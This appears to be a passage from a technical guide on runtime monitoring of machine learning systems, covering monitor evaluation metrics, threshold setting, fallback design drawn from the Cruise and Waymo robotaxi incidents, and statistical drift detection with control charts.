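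*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a range or set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled calibration images that the runway detector did not train on. For each one, they measure how far the predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. They then enlarge every future box by the 900th smallest of these margins. On average, the enlarged boxes will contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the new images and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. Fog that was absent from the calibration images breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across conditions, and the rate could be much lower in glare.

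Consistency checks compare successive outputs. A pedestrian should not vanish and reappear from one video frame to the next, and a car should not suddenly double in size. Experts can write such rules by hand, or software can learn typical patterns from data. Ferreira and colleagues note that checks built on expert knowledge need a new design for each application and seem to give more false alarms. They also cannot detect a steady error, such as when the model misses a snow-covered sign in every frame.

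### Three measures of a monitor's value

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that apply to any of these monitors. In the simplest version, engineers run the model and monitor on n labelled test cases and count:

- **Safety gain (SG)** = wrong outputs that the monitor rejects ÷ n
- **Residual hazard (RH)** = wrong outputs that it accepts ÷ n
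- **Availability cost (AC)** = correct outputs that it rejects ÷ n

SG + RH is the model's error rate without a monitor, and SG + AC is the share of cases the monitor rejects. The error rate among accepted outputs is RH ÷ (1 − SG − AC). This rate matters because the rest of the system will act on the accepted outputs.

The simple version treats all errors as equally dangerous. But it is worse for a car to miss a pedestrian in the road than one on the pavement. In the general version, engineers therefore estimate a *safety return* S and a *mission return* M for each case, which score how safe the system will be and how much of its job it will get done after a given output. The three measures become averages over all cases:

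- SG = average of S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- RH = average of S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
- AC = average of M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

In this version, a safety gain can be negative. If a false alarm makes a car brake hard in fast traffic, the monitor itself may cause an accident. The returns are hard to estimate because they depend on everything that happens afterwards, but engineers who write them down have to state which errors they consider dangerous.

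### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training or validation. They used the simple version of the measures and counted an image as wrong if the model missed the runway or reported a false one. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. Without a monitor, the model got 20.2% of images wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first three using the formulas above.

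| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
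| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the system catches almost half of the errors but rejects 40.8% of the images. The error rate among the images it accepts falls only from 20.2% to about 17.7%. The monitors reject about 903 images, of which about 215 are errors. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 182 errors.

Among monitors used alone, the OMS monitor performs best. It lowers the error rate among accepted images to about 18.1% while rejecting only 10.6% of all images. The model is wrong on about 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejects, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. If images were rejected at random, the figure would be about 20%.

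This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. The images it rejects come from outside the approach cone, where the system is not supposed to operate, so it should reject them even when the model is right. It makes more sense to exclude those images and measure what the other two monitors add. Inside the cone, the model is wrong on 19.6% of images. The OOD and OMS monitors together reject about a quarter of these images and reduce the error rate on the rest to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone rejects 9% and reduces it to 17.6%, so adding the OOD monitor here rejects more images without making the accepted outputs more reliable.

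Dario and colleagues view the monitors more favourably. They conclude that the three kinds complement each other, because their separate safety gains nearly add up when they work together. The gains do show that the monitors catch largely different errors, but three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would also do this. If the three monitors in the study were independent, their combined safety gain would be about 0.102, close to the actual 0.097. Dario and colleagues do accept that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

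### When the camera image is damaged

A second experiment shows when the OOD monitor is useful. Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways (extra brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths. They left the position and attitude data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. The table gives selected results, with percentages calculated from the published measures.

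| Damage | Errors without a monitor | Share of errors caught: OOD / OMS | Images rejected: OOD / OMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 100% / 12% | 99.8% / 15% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 13% |
| Severe defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% / 21% | 100% / 28% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 37% / 21% | 40% / 13% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% / 27% | 95% / 17% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% / 16% | 19% / 17% |

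The OOD monitor had the higher safety gain in 14 of the 15 conditions, and in six of them it left no measurable residual hazard. It did this by rejecting practically every image, which is sensible under severe noise, when the model is wrong four times out of five. Under mild noise, however, the model was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. In each row of the table, the share of errors it caught is close to the share of images it rejected. The monitor in effect turns the detector off when the camera image looks wrong, but it is poor at picking out the individual images that the model will misread.

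Under severe noise, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of errors while rejecting 13% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. They recommend running the ODD and OOD checks first, so that the OMS monitor only judges fairly normal images. Fog is also outside the written ODD, so a visibility sensor like the one in the stop-sign example could have detected it directly.

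### Is unfamiliarity a good sign of error?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject wrong outputs, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a proxy for that. One problem is that "out of distribution" has no exact boundary. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. After the first step, the images no longer looked like the training data, but the classifier was still right about most of them, so a detector that rejected them all would discard mostly correct outputs.

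The more serious problem is that models also fail on familiar inputs. To show how much this matters, the team simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which dataset each image came from. They paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and ran two networks on every combination. The unfamiliar data included new types of object, distorted images and *adversarial attacks*, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool a model. The perfect detector should have done best on new types of object, because the model is always wrong about those. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, all of them on ordinary images. It missed a larger share with distorted images and adversarial attacks.

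They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were tested on detecting unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) inputs or on detecting errors. A buyer who chooses a monitor by its published OOD score could therefore miss the one that detects errors best.

Dario and colleagues argue that a system needs several monitors because different monitors address different threats. Three of them also wrote the 2022 paper, so the two positions are compatible. An OMS monitor that only has to find errors among normal images can fail when the camera malfunctions, while a crude brightness check can still work. The runway results support using an OOD monitor to detect camera failures, but not relying on it to catch the model's ordinary mistakes. Engineers should therefore test every monitor against actual errors, on both normal and damaged inputs.

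### Training a monitor on damaged data

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate how safely the first will perform on degraded inputs. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step method from the University of York, where AMLAS also originated. Engineers identify what could degrade the inputs, create degraded datasets, measure the first model's performance on each, label each dataset by how safe that performance is, prepare the labelled images for training, train the monitor, and test it.

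They tried the method on a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They used haze and blur to represent the effects of fog, rain and a dirty lens. Haze replaces each pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the fog colour and ε sets the strength. They applied all 25 combinations of five haze levels and five blur levels to each of the 4,110 test images, producing 102,750 images.

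Each dataset's label was the action a car should take given the classifier's accuracy on that dataset. The car should drive normally if accuracy was at least 70%, limit its top speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and stop driving itself if it was below 40%. Fifteen of the 25 datasets fell into the first group, seven into the second and three into the third. The monitor, a small neural network, learned to assign single images to these groups and was right for 92% of the test images.

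A monitor that always answered "normal driving" would score 60% on this test, because 15 of the 25 datasets have that label. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the monitor had probably trained on other versions of most signs in its test. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all images of each runway in the same set. The York monitor was also tested only on haze and blur, the two kinds of damage it had learned, so the result doesn't show how it would handle glare or a cracked lens.

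Every image takes its label from the whole dataset, so the monitor estimates how hard the conditions are for the classifier, not whether it will misread a particular sign. This could still be very useful because, unlike a general OOD detector, the monitor learns to distinguish light haze, which is harmless to this classifier, from harmful heavy haze. Vardal and colleagues call the work an initial demonstration and plan more realistic tests. They also suggest requiring several high-risk images in a row before a warning, because people may switch off a monitor that warns too often.

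### Setting the threshold from costs

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the value at which the system starts rejecting outputs. The choice should depend on the cost of a miss, C_miss, which is the harm from accepting a wrong output, and the cost of a false alarm, C_false, which is the harm from rejecting a correct one. If an output has probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs p × C_miss on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

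p > C_false ÷ (C_miss + C_false).

If accepting a wrong output does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the system should reject any output with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being wrong. This assumes that rejecting a wrong output does no harm, which is true only if the fallback works.

A monitor's score is rarely a reliable probability, so engineers usually need labelled test cases to choose a threshold. They calculate C_miss × RH + C_false × AC for each possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest total. The example below uses invented results for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and counts each false alarm as one unit of loss.

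| Reject if the risk score is above | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 300 | 400 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 80 | 380 | 830 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 610 | 1,510 |

The middle threshold is best if a miss causes a loss of 20, and the strictest is best if the loss is 50. The monitor is the same in both cases, so a supplier cannot set the threshold properly without knowing how much the deployer loses from errors.

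The same calculation can show whether a monitor is worth having. On the ordinary runway images, if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the OMS monitor alone is the best choice in the table. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best choice is to refuse every image, which means not using the detector at all. Using all three monitors together is never the best choice, because leaving out the OOD monitor is better below a ratio of about 4.7 to 1 and refusing every image is better above it. Including some damaged images could change this result, so engineers need to estimate how often such damage occurs.

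A monitor's threshold that works on test data may not work on a new threat. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, unfamiliar objects and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when the team set them using normal images plus examples of the threat the monitor would face. They worked less well without those examples, and adding a mixture of other threats did not make up the difference. The team concluded that engineers who do not know which threat to expect should set thresholds using only normal data.

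Dang and colleagues also found that choosing the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a common method, produced a monitor that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are real errors. Maximising the g-mean instead avoids this failure and usually rejects fewer correct outputs. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. Neither formula includes how much harm an accident would do. Engineers who know this should use it directly when setting the threshold, and should include examples of the threats from their hazard analysis in the data they use to set it.

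## Choosing what happens when a check fails

The threshold calculation assumed that rejecting a wrong output does no harm. That depends on what the system does next, since a car that rejects a camera image, for example, is still moving. Engineers therefore have to design and test the fallback as carefully as the monitor.

### The main options

The simplest fallback is to withhold the output. COMPOSER does this when it labels a patient "indeterminate", which is safe because doctors and nurses are already looking after the patient. But staff must be able to tell a withheld score from a low one, or they may take the missing alert as a sign that the patient is at low risk. In a system that acts continuously, something else has to replace the withheld output. An aircraft could rely on its other navigation equipment when one runway image is rejected, but a broken camera causes hundreds of rejections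 in a row, so the fallback has to work for much longer.

Sometimes the system can get a better answer instead. Ferreira and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as removing haze from an image with software, switching from a faulty sensor to a backup, or having a model answer "vehicle" when it cannot tell a car from a truck. These repairs work when engineers know the likely cause of the error. If the object belongs to no category the model has learned, Ferreira and colleagues advise against counting on a better estimate. Returning to an earlier version of the model can help after a bad update, but it is too slow for a single input.

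Asking a person makes sense when a case is ambiguous and can wait. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends having people authorise actions and choose how to recover, and using automatic protection for collisions and loss of balance, which happen too fast for a person to respond.

Restricting operation keeps part of the service running. A car can drive more slowly, and a robot arm can use less force or work in a smaller area. The reduced mode needs its own stated limits and its own evidence.

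A regulator can also impose restrictions. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

The last option is to stop in a minimal risk condition, but stopping is safe only in some domains. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop at once. A walking robot that freezes may fall over, and one carrying a patient or a pan of hot oil has to put its load down first. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Engineers have to define the safe state for each task, and the system needs enough power, braking and sensing left to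 reach it.

### Runtime assurance

A simpler component that engineers can verify may be able to take over from the machine learning model. Control engineers call this arrangement a *Simplex* design, and in aviation it is known as *runtime assurance*. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, explain the version in F3269, a 2017 standard from the standards organisation ASTM. They apply it to an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway:

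1. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. A simple controller steers the aircraft using these estimates. Nobody can fully verify the network, so the design treats its output as untrusted even when the images are good.
2. A monitor checks the network's behaviour continuously. It is conventional software with its own certification.
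3. While the checks pass, a switch sends the network's output to the rest of the aircraft.
4. When a check fails, the switch connects a verified backup, which takes over with some restrictions.

The safety argument then holds even if the network is sometimes wrong, but only if the switch acts while the backup can still recover.

Suppose a wheel leaves the runway when the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centre line, and a faulty network makes the aircraft drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor and switch take one second to respond, which adds 1 metre of drift, and the backup needs another 3 metres to straighten the aircraft. The switch must therefore trigger by the time the aircraft is 6 metres off the line. If engineers set the limit at 8 metres, the aircraft will reach 12 metres and leave the runway, even though every part worked as designed.

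At twice the sideways speed, the backup might need four times the distance, or 12 metres. No limit on position alone could then keep the aircraft on the runway, so the monitor has to check the heading as well.

Each part needs different evidence:

| Part | What engineers have to verify |
|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | It cannot disable the other parts or take their computing time, and it triggers the backup rarely enough for the system to be useful |
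| Monitor | It detects every dangerous kind of error early enough, and a fault in the controller cannot blind it |
| Switch | It acts in time, without a jolt and without flipping back and forth |
| Backup | It can reach safety from every state in which it might take over, using sensors and power that will still be working |

A sudden switch between controllers could damage the aircraft, so He and Schumann's design can phase the old controller out gradually. The faulty output still has some influence during the phase-out, so engineers have to allow for that time when calculating the recovery distance. The design also has rules against repeated switching, similar to the fog requirement, which sets a higher visibility for speeding up again than for slowing down.

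He and Schumann also extend the standard design by adding a second neural network. In their simulations, one network had a small bias on one side of the centre line, while the other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor can try the other before switching to the backup, which should keep the aircraft working normally for longer. But the second network is also untrusted, so the argument for its safety depends on the monitor and on the simulations that mapped where each network does well. Each simulated runway run takes about three minutes, which limits how many conditions the team can cover.

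Runtime assurance is harder to apply when a system relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A backup for taxiing might be able to use satellite navigation, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is often hard to design a simple controller that can detect what is around it without machine learning. For complex vehicles that rely on cameras, the default fallbacks are therefore a human driver or emergency braking. A driver may be too slow, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a fast road. Ferreira and colleagues think that how to get such vehicles back to safety deserves much more research.

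### A time budget

Whether a fallback can work at all is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) that can see 60 metres ahead and brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2a = 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres.

If a stationary obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the car can travel 37.5 metres before it must brake. At 15 metres per second, that takes 2.5 seconds. This leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds if the monitor needs half a second of consistent readings, the computer takes 0.3 seconds to choose a response and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage.

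The budget changes quickly with the conditions:

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.5 m | 2.5 s |
| Slippery road, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 45 m | 1.0 s |
| View reduced to 30 m | 22.5 m | 0.5 s |
| Speed raised to 20 m/s | 40 m | 1.0 s |
| Speed lowered to 10 m/s | 10 m | 5.0 s |

Slowing from 15 to 10 metres per second doubles the time available, which makes lower speed a useful fallback. Engineers should also plan for the slowest likely response, because a system that usually reacts in one second but occasionally takes three will sometimes hit the obstacle.

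If the fallback is a driver who has ten seconds to take over, the car would travel 150 metres before braking began and 172.5 metres before it stopped, nearly three times its 60-metre view. At that viewing distance, engineers could rely on this handover only at speeds up to about 5.7 metres per second, or 13 mph. The ten-second figure is an assumption. For a real design, engineers would check UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and test how long drivers take.

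A ten-second handover can work when the car knows about the problem well in advance, for example when its approved area ends at a motorway exit a kilometre ahead. The car must be able to drive safely until the driver has taken control. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, the car itself has to brake.

### The limits of a human fallback

A design that relies on the driver to take over is incomplete without the driver's response time, error rate and maximum workload. Engineers should find these out as they would for any other component.

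Someone who has had nothing to do for an hour is probably not watching the road when the system hands over control. Skills can also fade when the system does most of the work, and this affects clinicians too. Even a person who looks up still has to work out what is happening. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover include the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining, but few people could absorb all that in two seconds.

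A handover can also leave nobody in control, for example when the car has stopped steering but the driver believes it is still steering. The system should therefore confirm that the person has taken control, and record when. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for tests of how quickly and how well people take over under realistic workloads and communication delays. A test with an alert volunteer who expects the alarm will give misleadingly good results.

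Remote assistance removes the driver but has many of the same limits. An assistant sees the scene through the car's cameras, needs a working network, and can help only a limited number of cars at once.

### Cruise: a fallback with an unsafe assumption

In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian, stopped, and lost track of them. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian, who ended up pinned almost entirely under the rear of the car.

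Pulling over is normally a good fallback, because a car at the kerb is less likely to be hit than one in a traffic lane. But it is dangerous if someone is under the car, which is most likely just after a collision, when the car is also likely to pull over.

Koopman and Widen rightly reject Cruise's claim that nobody could have foreseen the event. Anyone analysing the hazards of the pull-over manoeuvre only had to consider where a pedestrian might be after the car had hit one. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

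A fallback therefore needs its own entries in the deployment assumptions log. For a pull-over, one entry could be "nobody is touching or underneath the car", with the rule that after any possible contact with a person, the car stays still until a human has checked it. This rule means some cars will block a lane after hitting a plastic bag, but that is a much smaller harm, provided someone can check the car quickly.

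### San Francisco: when every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road.

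The best figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing that includes data Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. The remaining 4% is about 64 cases, which matches the count of at least 63 manual retrievals reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The filing shows that the figure of more than 1,500 stalled "robotaxis" in SFCTA's summary is a count of stoppages, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

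A stopped car blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut, and a public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the cars still had to get off the streets, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

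City staff were dealing with an emergency, so these records are probably missing many incidents. The power cut would also have caused delays without any robotaxis, and SFMTA says its effects are hard to separate from those of the robotaxis. The blocked ambulance and the hotline calls are much clearer evidence of problems caused by the robotaxis than the general congestion is.

Accounts of the cause differ somewhat but are compatible. Waymo emphasizes the surge in requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile phone service also failed, so cars lost contact with the company. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The power cut made cars need help and may also have cut their contact with the company, which had too few people to answer.

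Earlier warnings included a 2023 incident in which a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile network. In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster knocked out communications or traffic signals. In June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

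### Testing fallbacks under simultaneous demand

A remote support team that is large enough on normal days can still fail badly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 12 people support 400 cars, and each request takes one minute. If each car needs help once an hour, the team gets about seven requests a minute and can handle 12, so most cars get a quick answer.

In a power cut, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The team can still release only 12 cars a minute. Each released car drives for ten minutes before stopping again, so about 120 cars are moving and the other 280 are stopped. The average stop lasts about 23 minutes. Each car has become six times as likely to need help, and most of the fleet is now blocking the road.

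Waymo told the March 2026 hearing that about 70 people were on duty at any time to assist its entire fleet, CBS News reports. Even if all 70 had worked only on the outage area, each would have had 12 cars to cover. The company declined to give supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

Hiring more people would help, but Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff release them also matters. A worker who sees only one car at a time may tell it to move when it has nowhere to go. Koopman and Widen suggest a fleet-wide rule that keeps other robotaxis off a road where one is already stuck.

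Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. This reduces the surge but also removes some of the checks that the company had added for safety, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars make the right choice without them. Waymo told the hearing that it had also trained more hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies in July 2026, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July.

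Engineers could look for such problems before release by challenging their own safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing down *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be wrong. For the claim that remote staff will free any stopped car within two minutes, defeaters include a surge in requests, a dead phone network, a jammed hotline and another robotaxi in the way. All four could happen during the same power cut, so testing them one at a time is not enough.

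SFMTA asks regulators to require emergency plans that suit the size of each fleet. Companies would test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road, and update them as the fleet grows. A requirement that engineers could test might read as follows, with all values invented for illustration:

*Mobile service fails in a third of the city, and every car there reaches a dark traffic light within the same ten minutes. At least 99% of the cars leave the traffic lane within two minutes without human help. Staff answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and move any car that blocks them within five minutes. The company repeats the test whenever the fleet grows by a quarter.*

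Engineers can do most of this without blocking a real street. They can simulate the cars, send a flood of recorded requests to the remote staff, and ask city dispatchers to call the hotline during the exercise. They can then disconnect a few real cars from the network on a closed road to check that the cars pull over by themselves.

The same problem can occur in a hospital. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 mammograms a week and passes 5% of them to a radiologist, who has time for those 50. If an upgrade to the X-ray machines makes the AI unreliable and the hospital turns it off, the radiologist has 1,000 to read. The hospital needs either spare readers or an agreed limit on how long women can wait. It can also upgrade the machines one at a time. With five equally busy machines, a problem with the first upgrade would leave the radiologist with about 240 mammograms that week.

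## Detecting gradual decline across many cases

If a model goes from missing 5% of cancers to missing 8%, a runtime monitor may still accept every output. Detecting the decline requires results from many cases and a baseline to compare them with. The best method depends mainly on how soon ground truth is available, and for how many cases.

| Ground truth | Example | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
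| Prompt | A model forecasts blood pressure 15 minutes ahead | The error rate, updated after every case |
| Late | A shop learns weeks later whether a customer paid | The error rate, and an earlier outcome or the inputs in the meantime |
| For a sample only | Experts re-read 200 scans a month | The error rate in the sample, with its margin of error |
| None | Nobody checks the model's answers | Inputs and outputs, as proxies |

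### How many labelled cases a test needs

Suppose a model missed 5% of positive cases at release, and a hospital wants to know whether the rate has risen to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a one-sided test, the number of positive cases it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)]² ≈ 383.

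The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Only patients who have the disease count, because they are the only ones in whom the model can miss it. If 2% of patients have the disease and the hospital sees 100 patients a day, it gets two positive cases a day and needs about 190 days to collect enough of them. Over that time, a model at the higher rate would miss the disease in about 31 patients instead of 19.

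Larger declines take much less time to find. A rise to 11% needs only about 108 positive cases, or 54 days.

The formula assumes a single test at the end. If the hospital repeats the test every week as results accumulate, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, raising the total risk well above 5%. Waiting until day 190 is no better, because the hospital could have detected a severe fault much earlier. Control charts are designed for repeated checks.

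### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that separate ordinary, unavoidable variation from changes that need an explanation. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend that hospitals use these charts, which come from manufacturing, to monitor clinical models.

The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single value falls outside the limits, which are usually three standard deviations from the average. It is good at detecting sudden jumps. For small, lasting changes, a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart is better, because it keeps a running total of deviations. To detect an increase, the update rule is

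Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h.

Here xₜ is the latest value, μ₀ is the normal average, k is an allowance for small deviations, and h is the alarm limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation as a common choice for k and four standard deviations for h. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset a later decline.

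Suppose a screening AI normally recalls 6% of women, and the weekly rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the rate settles at 7%, the CUSUM grows by about 0.5 a week and passes 4 in the ninth week. At that rate, a Shewhart chart with its limit at 9% would raise an alarm only about once in 44 weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, the Shewhart chart will probably raise an alarm in the first week and the CUSUM in the second, so it makes sense to run both. Raising the CUSUM threshold h from 4 to 5 would reduce false alarms but delay detection of the smaller change to the eleventh week.

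For yes-or-no outcomes, engineers can update the total after every case. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, did this with records of newborn babies at a hospital in Bristol. Their bad outcome was a low Apgar score, a rating of a baby's condition five minutes after birth. The same method works for a model's missed cases. Each case adds one of two weights:

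- Bad outcome: ln[R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)]
- Good outcome: ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)]

In these formulas, p is the normal rate of bad outcomes and R is the factor increase in the odds that the chart should detect. Among first-time mothers, p was 0.6% and the chart was designed to detect a 50% increase in the odds, so R was 1.5. A low score added about 0.402 and a normal score subtracted about 0.003. With the limit at 1, three low scores within about 70 births would trigger an alarm.

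Sibanda and Sibanda used simulations to find how the limit affects detection speed and false alarms. The times in brackets are based on the hospital's 2005 rate of about 1,970 such births a year.

| Limit | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,730 births (11 months) | 710 births (4 months) |
| 1.5 | 4,420 births (27 months) | 1,300 births (8 months) |

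The lower limit was chosen because a missed decline was considered worse than a false alarm. In the 2005 records, the chart for first-time mothers signalled twice. Across all mothers there were 27 low scores, ten more than expected, so a real rise is plausible. But at this limit the chart would produce about one false alarm a year even if nothing had changed.

For the model that misses 5% of positive cases, a chart designed to detect a rise to 8% would add 0.47 for each miss and subtract 0.03 for each detection. With a limit of 3, a sudden rise in the miss rate to 20% would trigger an alarm after roughly 45 positive cases, or about three weeks. All of these charts need an accurate baseline. A team that estimates the normal rate from a few unusually good weeks will get false alarms once performance returns to normal.

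### Late labels and labelled samples

When labels arrive late, the delay adds to the time the test needs. In *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, Baier and Dragiev describe models that decide whether an online shopper may pay after delivery. The company may wait weeks to learn whether a customer has paid, and a fault could cost it a lot of money in the meantime.

Using an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. For example, Feng and colleagues suggest checking a model of 30-day survival against survival at five days. This can give early warning of a decline, but it does not measure how well the model predicts 30-day survival, since the model could get worse at predicting later deaths while still predicting early ones well.

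Engineers also have to compare cases of the same age. Suppose a lender counts a loan as bad after three missed monthly payments. None of last month's loans can have missed three payments yet, so including them would make the model's recent approvals look better than they are.

If labels are expensive, experts can label a random sample. This is harder for rare conditions. At 2% prevalence, finding 383 positive cases means checking about 19,000 patients. Experts can instead check more patients who scored just below the alert threshold, where misses are probably more common. They then weight the results so that each score group counts in proportion to its size.

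A second model can make estimates from a small expert-labeled sample more precise. Suppose the second model labels 10,000 cases, and by its labels the deployed model is wrong 7% of the time. Experts label a random 300 of those cases and find an error rate two percentage points higher than the second model's labels gave for the same 300. Adding the two points gives a corrected estimate of 9%. Prediction-powered methods work this way, using the expert sample to keep the second model's mistakes from biasing the estimate.

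*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to continuous monitoring. It defines a shift as harmful when the model's average loss since deployment rises too far above its original level. This definition excludes harmless changes, but a long average can hide a recent rise in loss. If the error rate is 6% for 50 weeks and then doubles, the average ten weeks later is only 7%. An average over a recent window or a CUSUM would react faster.

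### Comparing input distributions

Without labels, engineers can check whether current inputs still resemble the old ones. The *population stability index* (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, divides a feature or score into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

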